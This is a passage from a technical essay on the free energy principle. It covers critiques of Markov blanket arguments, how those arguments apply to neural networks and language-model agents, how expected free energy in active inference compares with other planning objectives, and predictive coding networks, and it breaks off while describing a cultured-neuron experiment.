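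In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied how often the blanket fails in linear systems with weak influences. If every noise term has Γ = 1, the critical entry is approximately −¼ times the sum, over all blanket variables, of each variable's influence on the outside times its influence on the inside. This sum is zero only if the terms happen to cancel or the influences have a special structure, such as a one-way circle or perfect symmetry. Aguilera and colleagues argue that organisms depend on asymmetric exchanges with their environment, so the systems that satisfy the principle are not typical of living things. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) extends the test to two standard models of systems with such asymmetries.

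### Replies about sparse coupling

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) concede in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, a reply to Biehl and colleagues, that missing influences do not imply a blanket. They restrict the principle to systems that have both the missing influences and the blanket. To obtain both, they rule out solenoidal coupling between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. They acknowledge that early papers did not make this restriction explicit and that the 2019 monograph contains at least one technical error.

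Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, show that a linear system of this form has a Markov blanket if and only if a certain product of solenoidal couplings and statistical dependencies is zero. They suggest that this is likely in large systems with local interactions, because the couplings and dependencies are both mostly zero and are rarely nonzero in the same places.

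This argument depends on how the number of nonzero entries grows with the length of the lists. Two random lists of 10,000 numbers with 10 nonzero entries each have, on average, 0.01 nonzero positions in common. If 1 per cent of the entries are nonzero, the average rises to one, and for lists of a million numbers it is 100. The positions are also unlikely to be random, since nearby variables tend to interact with the same neighbours. Heins and Da Costa leave open whether suitable systems are rare, because the answer depends on which systems one expects to find in nature. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, a 2022 overview, makes a stronger claim, citing a proof that the blanket property holds with probability one for many sufficiently large coupled systems. It also mentions a way to measure how far a system departs from a strict blanket.

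Using paths instead of states solves the problem more directly. As with training histories, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(−A), where the action A sums the squared departures from the flow, here over all variables. A also includes the divergence of the flow, which does not affect the argument. Under the third premise, no term in A contains both e and m. Given the blanket's path and the starting states, exp(−A) therefore splits into one factor for the outside and one for the inside, so the outside and inside paths are independent.

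In the example, someone who knows the hand's whole movement learns nothing more about the object from the state of the brain. The path version repairs the fourth premise, but it requires the blanket's complete history. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (Spisak and Friston, 2026) uses this version.

### A blanket in a model and a boundary in the world

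Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning with statistical models. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables that, once their values are known, makes the rest of the model irrelevant for predicting it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and co-authors object that the free energy literature treats this property of a model as a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane, without justification.

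Suppose a model of a house contains the temperatures of the outside air, the wall and the room. If heat passes only through the wall, the wall's temperature (with its history) forms a blanket. If the modeller adds an open window, the wall's temperature alone no longer forms a blanket, although the wall hasn't changed. A set of variables can also form a blanket without lying on any surface. Aguilera and colleagues draw a similar distinction between causal influence and statistical dependence, and compare it to the difference between how brain regions are wired and how their activity is correlated.

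Defenders can reply that they define a thing by its blanket and do not claim to discover boundaries. *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes the principle as a method that applies to "things" defined by stipulation. This reply makes the principle consistent but weakens the claim that physics identifies agents, because someone still has to choose the variables, and a different choice can give a different agent.

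### From the blanket to a belief

Even a perfect blanket does not show that the internal states perform inference. In the 2013 version, the belief q depended only on the internal state. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy the premises but for which no such q exists. They showed that where one exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the true distribution p(e|b). If q may depend on the blanket as well, the claim becomes trivially true, because one can set q equal to p(e|b).

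The 2019 version avoids these counterexamples by using the most likely internal state m(b). But m(b) is calculated from b, so it cannot contain more information about the outside than the blanket does. Biehl and colleagues therefore question whether the inside is what encodes the belief.

The right bead's position at any given moment is also a poor guide to the belief it supposedly encodes. The encoded value 0.5b has a standard deviation of 0.71, while the actual position m scatters around it with a standard deviation of 1. Friston and colleagues accept in their 2020 reply that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. They compare this to brain recordings, where researchers average many responses to the same stimulus to see a clear signal.

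They also concede that the gap between F and −ln p(b,m) need not be constant, although their slopes are equal only when it is. They therefore claim that one can always read persisting systems as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that these systems minimise variational free energy.

Aguilera and colleagues also criticise papers that equate the average flow of the external states, given b, with the rate at which their most likely value changes. For the beads, suppose that b = 2. The most likely position of the left bead is 1, where the forces on it balance, so its average flow is zero. But the middle bead is on average moving back at a rate of 1, so the most likely position of the left bead is falling at a rate of 0.5. The average flow ignores the motion of the blanket, and therefore the system's history. In simulations by Aguilera and colleagues, the two quantities diverged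 even with very little noise.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agree in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* that earlier papers were ambiguous on this point, but they maintain that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret the slopes and minima of surprise and free energy.

The beads also show how little the conclusion requires. The equation for the right bead, dm/dt = −(m − 0.5b) + noise, is gradient descent on −ln p(b,m) with added noise, and it is also the ordinary law for a spring in a thick fluid. Calling the motion inference does not change any prediction about the bead. Friston and colleagues accept this generality because they intend the principle to apply to anything that has a blanket. But a description that fits beads as well as brains cannot by itself be evidence that a brain, or a neural network, represents its surroundings in any stronger sense than a bead does.

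### A principle like least action

Defenders of the free energy principle usually compare it to the principle of least action in classical mechanics. For a thrown ball, the action is the difference between kinetic and potential energy, added up over the flight. The ball follows a path whose action barely changes when the path is altered slightly. Physicists can't use this principle to predict a particular throw until they specify the ball's mass and the form of gravity. If the prediction then fails, they blame those details and keep the principle.

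Friston and colleagues likewise call the free energy principle "almost" tautological and say it is not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. In their view, it describes things defined in a certain way and yields falsifiable claims only when someone applies it to a specific class of systems or commits to a specific generative model. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats this position.

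Defenders of the principle are right that no experiment can refute a mathematical implication, but a counterexample can, and Biehl and colleagues gave one for the 2013 version. Experiments can also show that a given system does not satisfy the premises. A principle without falsifiable content therefore still needs a correct proof and evidence that it applies.

The comparison with mechanics is also weak because we can usually learn little about one animal or network from a generative model of another. In mechanics, the mass and strength of gravity measured in one throw also apply to the next, so each experiment constrains the others. The principle of least action is useful because physicists have found simple, reusable expressions for energy to put into it. The free energy principle would need generative models of similar quality.

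### What a testable model must add

Before making a prediction, a modeller has to specify which measurable variables belong to the inside, the outside and the blanket, and over what timescale. The modeller must also write down the generative model p(e,b), choose a form for the belief q, and say which internal variables encode which parameters of q. The model also needs rates of change, because the location of a minimum does not determine how fast or by what route a system approaches it. The predictions should then concern data that the modeller did not use for fitting, and should differ from those of a rival model.

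Spisak and Friston's network depends on assumptions from outside the free energy principle. They assume that each neuron's state lies between −1 and 1 and follows an exponential distribution whose slope depends on its input, and that neurons pass on exact multiples of their states. They need such choices to obtain update rules that researchers can simulate and compare with other networks.

A successful active inference model would not confirm the argument from Markov blankets, because active inference doesn't depend on that argument. Biehl and colleagues say their criticism doesn't apply to approaches that simply assume an agent minimises free energy. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, explicitly separates active inference from the free energy principle. He argues that the principle does not determine what an agent optimises when it acts, and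 he derives perception and action from a single Kullback-Leibler divergence without using the principle. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, still bases his case for using active inference in robots on the principle, but he claims only that it can describe persisting systems "under suitable assumptions", and he presents no comparisons with existing methods.

### A feedforward network answering one query

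The definitions can be applied to three kinds of artificial system. In a trained feedforward network, the obvious states are the activations of each layer. The weights are fixed, the input arrives once, and each layer computes once. There is usually no noise and no steady state, since the computation ends when the output appears.

Drawing many inputs from a data set still gives a distribution of activations. In this distribution, each hidden layer forms a blanket in Pearl's sense, because it screens off the layers above from the input. But this independence is trivial, since a layer's activations determine all those above it. The network also has no active states, because its output does not affect the input during the query.

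A classifier may still perform approximate inference if its outputs are close to the true class probabilities. It would do so because the training loss rewards accurate probabilities, not because the network persists. Langevin training fits the first two premises much better if the weights are taken as the states, but there, too, the weights do not act on the training data.

### A recurrent network

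A recurrent network whose neurons continuously influence one another comes closer. One example is the network that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied in 1988, with noise added to each neuron. Its state changes by a fixed rule plus noise, as the first premise requires. Because activity decays and the tanh function limits the feedback, the network also settles into a steady state, even where its activity is chaotic.

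The blanket is harder to establish. In the original network every neuron influences every other, so the only blanket around a neuron is all the other neurons. A designer can connect the network to an environment through separate input and output neurons, which satisfies the third premise's requirement that certain influences be absent. But the connections are generally not symmetric, so the hidden neurons and the environment may remain correlated given the present state of the inputs and outputs, as in the example of the hand. Only conditioning on the complete history of the inputs and outputs would reliably remove this correlation.

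Spisak and Friston give every neuron a Markov blanket. The signals that two neurons exchange form the boundary between them, and larger groups of neurons have blankets of their own. In the paper's equations, each signal is the sending neuron's state multiplied by a fixed weight. If the weights are not zero, the signals determine both states exactly, and two quantities with no remaining uncertainty are independent. The blankets in this model therefore follow from how Spisak and Friston defined the signals.

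Many recurrent networks in machine learning start from a reset state, read a short sequence and stop. They may never come near a steady state, so only the path version could apply to them.

### A language-model agent with tools and memory

The four groups seem easy to identify for an agent built on a language model. User messages and tool results are sensory states, and replies and tool calls are active states. The agent's working text and stored notes are internal states, and websites, files and people are external states. All exchange between the agent and its surroundings passes through a log of messages, so the interface is cleaner than in most animals.

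The latest message alone is not a blanket. If the agent edited a file an hour ago, its notes and the file both still contain the change, even if the current message does not mention it. The complete log comes closer to being a blanket, but the path argument also requires that the starting states are known or independent. A language model's weights already contain information about the world from training. They can encode a city's street plan, for example, so the inside and the outside are correlated before the log begins. Obtaining a blanket would require treating the weights as a known starting state or including all of training in the path.

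The partition is also partly a choice. An engineer can count the memory store as part of the agent or as an external tool. If all access to the store goes through recorded calls, either choice can give a blanket, so the blanket criterion does not determine where the agent ends.

The steady-state assumption fits these agents worst. The working text grows until a program shortens or deletes it, notes accumulate, and many agents stop when they finish a task. An agent that repeats one narrow task can have a long-run distribution over its answers, as the word-generating agents of Song and colleagues do. But that distribution describes which answers recur. It does not show that the agent acts to keep itself in existence, and usually an operator keeps it running.

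Kenny clarifies this difference by comparing organisms with language models. Both predict what comes next, but a language model's predictions depend on past text and the statistics of language. An organism's predictions also reflect a requirement that next-word prediction lacks: its future sensations must stay within the range typical of its steady state, such as a normal body temperature. An engineer can write preferred observations into an agent directly, but those preferences then come from the design rather than from the physics of persistence.

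## Active inference and expected free energy

An engineer can build an active inference agent without relying on the argument from Markov blankets. The agent needs a model of its environment, a description of the observations it prefers and a rule for choosing plans. The usual rule favours plans with low expected free energy, a score that falls when a plan is expected to produce preferred observations or provide information. Researchers disagree about whether this score follows from minimising free energy or is a separate assumption. Agents that use the score explore, but most of the evidence comes from small tasks in which exploring helps.

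### The parts of a discrete agent

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) sets out the standard version, with discrete time steps and finitely many hidden states s, observations o and actions. The agent's model has a transition matrix B for each action, which gives the probability of each next state from each current state, and a likelihood matrix A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. These matrices only approximate the environment's true probabilities. Instead of a reward, the agent has a preferred distribution p*(o), which gives desirable observations high probability. A plan π is a sequence of actions.

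Suppose that one of two doors hides a reward and a cue points to the correct door 90 per cent of the time. The hidden state is the reward's position, which no action changes. The likelihood matrix for the cue is:

| | Reward left | Reward right |
|---|---|---|
| Cue points left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cue points right | 0.1 | 0.9 |

To update its belief, the agent applies B to predict the current state, then uses Bayes' rule with the entries of A for its observation. If it starts at 50/50 and the cue points left, the new belief is 90/10. In larger models, the agent minimises variational free energy instead.

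An agent that does not know its matrices can learn them by counting. With one prior count for each of two observations, it gives each a probability of 0.5, and seeing one of them once raises its probability to 0.67. With ten prior counts for each, the same observation raises it only to 0.52, so an agent learns most from situations it has rarely met.

In many programs, the agent has access to its past actions, while in others it has to infer them from what it observed. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* compared the two kinds of agent on two navigation tasks and found that agents without access to their past actions could perform about as well as those with it.

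### Two ways to write expected free energy

The expected free energy of a plan is

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p*(o,s)],

where E is the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under the plan. The belief q(s|π) is the one it expects to hold before the next observation, and p*(o,s) is a version of its model biased towards preferred observations. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write the biased model as p*(o) × p(s|o). They then replace the true posterior p(s|o) with the agent's approximate posterior q(s|o), which assumes that inference has succeeded. This gives

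G(π) ≈ −E[ln p*(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o)‖q(s|π))].

The first term is low if the agent expects observations it prefers. The average in the second term is the expected information gain, which measures how far the agent expects the next observation to move its belief.

The information gain also equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus their average entropy once the state is known. Substituting this gives the second form:

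G(π) = KL(q(o|π)‖p*(o)) + E[H(p(o|s))].

Here the first term, called risk, is the divergence between predicted and preferred observations. The second, called ambiguity, is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the state. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the two forms are equal.

Before the agent reads the cue, both readings are equally likely, so their entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. If the agent knew where the reward was, the entropy would be 0.325 nats, which is the ambiguity. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the expected information from the cue about the reward's location.

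Some researchers define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. Millidge and colleagues call the two approaches mathematically equivalent, but *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) shows only that risk over states plus ambiguity is an upper bound on expected free energy. Two papers may therefore use "expected free energy" for different quantities. If the agent is also learning its matrices, G includes a novelty term, which rewards information about their entries.

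The agent usually chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G).

### Scoring the two doors

The agent can act for two steps and open only one door. The log preference for finding the reward is higher by c than that for finding nothing or waiting. Consulting the cue takes some effort, so its log preference is 0.2 lower than that of waiting. The scores below are −G, so higher is better, and they omit a constant shared by both plans.

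If the agent opens a door at once and then waits, it finds the reward half the time. Either way it learns where the reward is and gains 0.693 nats of information, so the score is 0.693 + 0.5c. If it consults the cue and then opens the door it indicates, the first step scores 0.368 − 0.2. In the second step it finds the reward 90 per cent of the time and resolves the remaining 0.325 nats of uncertainty, which brings the total to 0.493 + 0.9c.

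| Strength of preference c | Open at once | Cue first | Probability of consulting the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 2.29 | 48% |
| 5 | 3.19 | 4.99 | 75% |

The last column assumes that the agent chooses among three plans: open the left door, open the right door, or consult the cue first. The ranking changes at c = 0.5. Below that, the reward is not worth the effort of consulting the cue.

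The 0.368 nats do not affect the ranking. Opening a door also provides information, so the agent gains the same total of 0.693 nats under both plans. The cue is worth consulting only because it makes the reward more likely. Counting the information from the cue but not from the door would overstate the cue's value.

The same matrices and preferences lead to three different recommendations, depending on how the agent looks ahead and how information is counted. The calculation above lets the agent plan to react to the cue, as in sophisticated inference, a method that Friston and co-authors introduced in 2021. Many older programs score only fixed sequences, such as "consult the cue, then open the left door", under which the predicted chance of the reward stays at 50 per cent. These programs often also treat the time steps as independent, so they still count the full 0.693 nats for the door after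 the cue. They then credit the sequence with 1.061 nats, although there are only 0.693 to learn, and it beats opening at once by 0.168 at every value of c. If one counts the information correctly but keeps the fixed sequence, opening at once wins by 0.2 at every c.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) reports that reactive plans outperformed fixed action sequences in a maze experiment where actions had random effects.

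### The missing information term

The usual justification for expected free energy is an argument from consistency. If agents minimise free energy, they should expect to go on minimising it, and so should choose plans with low free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues object that expected free energy is not the obvious extension of variational free energy to the future. They propose what they call the free energy of the future:

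FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p*(o,s)].

The only change from G is that q(s|o), the belief after the observation, replaces q(s|π), the belief before it. Variational free energy also uses the belief after the observation. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

G(π) = FEF(π) − expected information gain.

The definition of G therefore adds the reward for information. Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. They write the biased model as a likelihood times q(s|π), which gives the information gain a positive sign, so minimising the free energy penalises it. With the form used earlier, p*(o) × q(s|o), the posterior cancels and only −E[ln p*(o)] remains, which has no information-gain term. So whether the free energy of the future discourages exploration depends on how one writes the biased model, but neither form rewards exploration.

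They also point out that variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, but expected free energy is a lower bound on the expected surprise relative to preferred observations if the agent's inference is accurate. This is a problem because an agent can lower its expected free energy by gaining information while the expected surprise stays the same.

As an alternative, Millidge and colleagues propose minimising the divergence between the predicted and the preferred joint distribution of states and observations. This objective, which *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) also uses, rewards information and reduces to variational free energy once the observation has arrived. But it also rewards noise. With the approximations above, it equals the risk term alone, so the ambiguity penalty disappears. If the agent has no preferences between outcomes, watching a coin toss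 scores 0.693, as much as opening a door, although the coin is unrelated to the reward. Under expected free energy, the coin toss scores zero.

### Attempts to derive the score

Supporters had already offered another justification. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) assumes that the system approaches a steady state and derives expected free energy as an upper bound on the surprise of its internal and active states. Friston and colleagues later derived a cost plus an information gain from the most likely paths of such a system. These derivations concern systems that satisfy the assumptions of the free energy principle, so they do not show that an engineer's agent, which need not have a steady state, should use the same score.

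Kenny avoids expected free energy. His agent models how hidden states follow one another, and each state includes a label for the current action. The agent treats future states and observations as unknowns, just like past states, and looks for the predictive distribution that diverges least from its model, subject to constraints. Standard mean-field methods can solve this. The resulting criterion differs from one form of expected free energy only by an entropy term, but Kenny notes that nobody in the active inference literature has used that form. His derivation shows that inference alone can select actions, but it does not imply that the agent will explore as a conventional active inference agent does.

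Nuijten and colleagues keep variational free energy as the objective but change the model, multiplying it by the agent's preferences and by three "epistemic priors". The first prior gives more weight to plans that leave many states possible, the second to states with predictable observations, and the third to observations from which the agent would learn about its parameters. The variational free energy of this enlarged model is the average expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity term that penalizes departure from the original model.

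Nuijten and colleagues see this as bringing planning under the same principle as perception, and mathematically it does. But they built the epistemic priors from the agent's own current beliefs and chose them so that expected free energy would result. Minimising variational free energy with ordinary priors does not produce the same behaviour. Millidge and colleagues' objection therefore still applies, because the drive to explore is still an added assumption, now part of the model instead of the objective.

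*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) makes the assumption explicit by requiring the expected information gain to be at least as large as the entropy of the goal distribution. The strength of this constraint determines how much the agent explores, and one strength reproduces expected free energy.

The new derivations allow planning by message passing, in which each part of the model exchanges short summaries with its neighbours, so there is no need to score every plan separately. According to *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025), planning then has the same computational complexity as ordinary variational inference on the same kind of model.

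However, simplifying the beliefs can remove the drive to explore. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) examines agents that learn their matrices. The standard method treats beliefs about the matrices as independent of beliefs about states and observations, so no imagined observation can change what the agent believes about its matrices, and the novelty term is exactly zero. To fix this, Waldeck gives every future step its own copy of the matrices, fixed at the current belief. The agent can then count the same information about the matrices again at each step, much as the fixed sequences counted the cue's information twice. Replanning after each real step limits this repeated counting.

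In two grid tasks, Waldeck's agent reached the goal in every episode. Message-passing planners with the same learning rule but a different planning objective either stopped improving or took a risky route. Removing the novelty terms showed that they caused the difference. In both tasks, only an agent that learns its model can find the safe route, so the result does not show how often novelty helps elsewhere.

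### Reward maximisation and control as inference

A preferred distribution can be turned into the reward ln p*(o), up to a constant. A reward maximiser that plans to react to the cue compares 0.5c with 0.9c − 0.2, so it too switches at c = 0.5. It doesn't need a separate term for information, because information that leads to better actions later already raises its expected reward.

The two agents differ when the information has no later use. Suppose an agent has one step and can either open a door or take a guaranteed outcome with a log preference of 0.6c. The reward maximiser always takes the guaranteed outcome, since 0.6c is more than the door's expected 0.5c. The active inference agent scores the door at 0.693 + 0.5c and prefers it whenever c is below 6.93, giving up some expected reward to learn something it can never use. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes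 active inference as sample-efficient by design because it seeks information, which is plausible for an agent that will keep using what it learns.

Active inference still falls within reinforcement learning. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) shows that minimising expected free energy with plans that react to observations is a convex Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the objective is a sum of fixed rewards, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. A convex one also allows curved functions of those frequencies, so its objective can include entropies.

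Control as inference also turns rewards into probabilities, but it computes which actions would be likely if the agent succeeded. This can make an agent too optimistic. For example, an agent might choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.5. Conditioning on success weights each option by its average exp(reward), which is 2.7 for the certain reward and 15.7 for the gamble. The agent therefore gambles 85 per cent of the time, as if it could control the gamble's outcome.

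Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, describe the alternatives as corrections to one objective. For this example the scores are:

| Objective | Certain reward | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Inference without correction | 1 | 2.76 |
| Expected reward | 1 | 0.50 |
| Expected reward plus entropy of outcomes (negative risk) | 1 | 0.83 |

The second row differs from the first by a correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and co-authors, which stops the agent from treating luck as something it controls. Full active inference planning needs both this correction and the terms for ambiguity and novelty. In three grid worlds, the full method outperformed versions that lacked either the correction or these terms. The experiments did not compare it with strong reinforcement learning programs that have their own ways of exploring.

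### Keeping options open

An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle tries to keep its future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. It avoids death because a dead agent has only one option. The principle has no preferred outcomes and no explicit reward for information. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares it with active inference on the same task.

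The agent's world is a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and the agent can store up to 30. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. The active inference agent prefers all states equally except zero energy, which it strongly disfavours. It chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(−d × G), where a larger d makes its choices more consistent.

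| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |

At d = 0.8 the two agents had similar lifespans. At higher values of d, the active inference agent settled at a single source and lived much longer. Its average lifespan rose from 539 steps at d = 0.5 to 4,883 at d = 10, where it spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one source. A third agent, which maximised its influence over its future observations (empowerment), also stayed near one source. Its search covered only five steps, too few to reach the other corner.

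Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that maximum occupancy combines exploration with survival, whereas active inference trades one for the other. The comparison depends on the penalty they set for death. The active inference agent's preference for being dead is one in a million, which implies a penalty of about 1,382. They instead used 100, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37, because the agent then both survived and explored. With the larger penalty, it lived far longer and explored less. With a penalty of zero and d below about 2.5, it rated near-starvation above being well fed.

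They also say that maximum occupancy has no parameter to tune. But the agent's designer decides which actions exist, which works like a preference. If one square had two buttons that did the same thing, the agent would value that square more because it offered more choices. The task also has no external measure of success, so whether wandering is better than surviving longer depends on what one wants from the agent.

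### Can any behaviour be fitted?

In that experiment, a single model produced agents that explored, stayed put or preferred to starve, depending on two numbers. Critics of active inference can go further and argue that any behaviour will fit some choice of model and preferences. This is easy to prove if the model includes a prior p(π) over plans, which modellers use to represent habits. The probability of a plan is then proportional to p(π) × exp(−G(π)), if we ignore the complexity term. If an animal chooses plans with frequencies b(π), a modeller can set p(π) proportional to b(π) × exp(G(π)), and the model will reproduce those frequencies exactly, whatever preferences it contains.

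Removing the prior over plans does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent consults the cue in 48 per cent of trials. A preference of c = 2 with an effort penalty of 0.2 explains this, but so does c = 3 with a penalty of 0.6, because the behaviour depends only on 0.4c − penalty, which is 0.6 in both cases. Reward maximisation has the same weakness, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. The objection therefore applies to any theory that infers goals from behaviour.

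Holding the preferences fixed while the situation changes restores some predictive power. If the cue becomes useless, pointing to the correct door only half the time, the first explanation predicts that the agent will still consult it in 29 per cent of trials, and the second predicts 22 per cent. A few hundred trials could distinguish the two. The modeller must also decide in advance how far ahead the agent looks and whether it plans to react to what it sees, because these choices alone reversed the ranking in the two-door example.

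These restrictions would make any theory of goals testable. Testing active inference in particular requires examining how it weighs information against preference. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) examines which predictions are specific to the theory and which would follow from any Bayesian account. It finds that minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising information gain only if beliefs are exact and the plan fully determines the observations. But observations that are certain in advance carry no information, so in that case the two objectives agree only because both are zero. In less trivial cases they can disagree, and experiments could use those cases to test the theory.

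The strictest test would fix d at 1, as in the formula that Nuijten and colleagues derive. If two plans have equal expected preferences and complexity, and there is no prior over plans, an extra nat of expected information should then make one plan e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. The modeller could measure c in choices where information plays no part and then predict, without further fitting, how much reward the agent will give up to learn something useless. If d is free, the model no longer makes this prediction, because preferences and information each have an adjustable weight. A reward maximiser with an adjustable curiosity bonus would then fit the same choices equally well.

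## Neural networks derived from free-energy minimisation

Active inference specifies what an agent should believe and do, but not how neurons could compute it. Several groups have tried to fill this gap with networks in which every neuron and connection changes to lower a free energy. Unlike the argument from Markov blankets, such networks can be compared directly with ordinary networks and with recordings from living neurons. Some work well, but in most cases their success comes from the mathematics of Gaussian models or Boltzmann machines, and the free energy principle mainly adds an interpretation.

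### Predictive coding networks

A predictive coding network has layers like an ordinary network, but the activity zₗ of a hidden layer may differ from what the layer below would produce. The energy adds up the squared differences:

E = ½ Σ |zₗ − Wₗσ(zₗ₋₁)|².

The input fixes z₀ and, during training, the desired output y fixes the top layer.

This energy is a variational free energy under two assumptions. First, in the generative model, each layer is Gaussian given the one below, with mean Wₗσ(zₗ₋₁) and variance 1, so the negative log probability of all the activities is E plus a constant. Second, the belief q about the hidden activities is a very narrow Gaussian of fixed width, centred on their current values. The entropy of q is constant and its mean energy is almost exactly E, so lowering E lowers the free energy. Because of the second assumption, the network finds only the most probable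 hidden activities and does not represent how uncertain they are.

Training alternates between inference, which changes the activities, and learning, which changes the weights. A small example has one input x = 1, one linear hidden neuron with activity z, and one output. Both weights are 1 and the desired output is 2. An ordinary forward pass gives z = 1, which leaves an error of 1 at the output. Inference then changes z to minimise ½(z − 1)² + ½(2 − z)². The minimum is at z = 1.5, where both layers have an error of 0.5. Learning then changes each weight in proportion to the error above it times the activity below it, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the lower weight and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for the upper one.

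Backpropagation would change both weights by 1, but it needs the upper weight's value to update the lower one. Many researchers doubt that the brain has access to such distant information. In predictive coding, each update uses only quantities at the two ends of the connection.

The two methods agree in a certain limit. For a linear network with one output, the energy left after inference is

E* = loss / (1 + Σ|Jₗ|²),

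where the loss is ½(y − f(x))² and Jₗ is the derivative of the output with respect to hidden layer l. In the example J = 1, so inference halves the energy from 0.5 to 0.25. If the sum is close to zero and hardly changes with the weights, E* has the same slopes as the loss, and predictive coding makes the same updates as backpropagation.

Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) reach this limit in *μPC* by adopting the scaling rules for width and depth. They divide the output by the width N and each residual layer's contribution by √(NL). Each |Jₗ|² is then of order 1/N, so the sum is of order L/N. They prove that E* converges to the loss in linear residual networks as L/N goes to zero. With random initial weights, E* was close to the loss once the width was about 32 times the depth.

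Their main aim was to train deep networks, which earlier work on predictive coding had failed to do. They attribute the failure to two problems. The signal vanishes or explodes as it moves up through the layers, as it can in ordinary networks. There is also a problem specific to inference, which is that the energy becomes very steep in some directions and very flat in others as the network gets deeper. If the steepest curvature is 1,000 times the flattest, steps small enough to be stable in the steep direction each remove less than 0.2 per cent of the remaining distance in the flat one.

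The new scaling, which the researchers call μPC, fixes only the first problem. That was enough to train residual networks of up to 128 layers, which they believe were the deepest trained with a local rule at the time. Accuracy reached about 98 per cent on MNIST after five passes through the data, and about 89 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, after fewer than 15. The best learning rates for weights and activities also carried over from small networks to large ones. For the Fashion-MNIST result, the researchers tuned an 8-layer network and reused its settings for the 128-layer one.

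Training these deep networks did not simply reproduce backpropagation. The deepest were only four times as wide as they were deep, and in the linear networks E* moved away from the loss during training at large width and depth. Inference also mattered, since accuracy fell when the networks used only one inference step instead of one per hidden layer. But both tasks are easy by current standards, and *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes the result as a first step towards more complex architectures. The result does not depend on the free energy principle, because the energy comes from a Gaussian model and the improvement that made it possible to train deep networks came from the theory of wide networks.

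### From a neuron's equation to a belief

Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston worked in the opposite direction. They began with a standard model of neurons and proved that, if activity and plasticity minimise the same cost function, this cost is the variational free energy of some generative model. For a single neuron with activity x between 0 and 1 and inputs oₖ that are either 0 or 1, the model is

dx/dt ∝ −ln[x/(1 − x)] + Σ wₖoₖ + h.

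The activity settles at an S-shaped function of the total input, and h sets how easily the neuron fires.

To see the connection with inference, treat x as the belief that a hidden source is on, and let D be the prior probability that it is. The free energy is

F = x ln[x / (D p(o|on))] + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x) / ((1 − D) p(o|off))].

Moving x down the slope of F gives

dx/dt ∝ −ln[x/(1 − x)] + ln[p(o|on)/p(o|off)] + ln[D/(1 − D)].

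If the inputs are independent given the source, the second term is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the two equations have the same form. The weights encode how strongly each input indicates the source, and h contains the prior. Learning amounts to counting how often each input was active while the source seemed to be on, as it does in an active inference agent that learns its matrices.

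The neuron's activity alone could never contradict this interpretation, because every weight has a likelihood that fits it. A weight of 2.2, for example, fits an input that is active with probability 0.75 when the source is on and 0.25 when it is off. The interpretation can be tested only through learning, because the weights must then change in a way that minimises the same free energy.

### The test on cultured neurons

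Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) carried out such a test in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*. They grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated the neurons through 32 of them. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Each of the first 16 stimulating electrodes copied source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 with probability 0.25, and the other 16 did the reverse. The cultures received one pattern per second for 256 seconds, then rested for 244 seconds. The researchers repeated this session 100 times over about 14 hours, using the same sequence of patterns each time.

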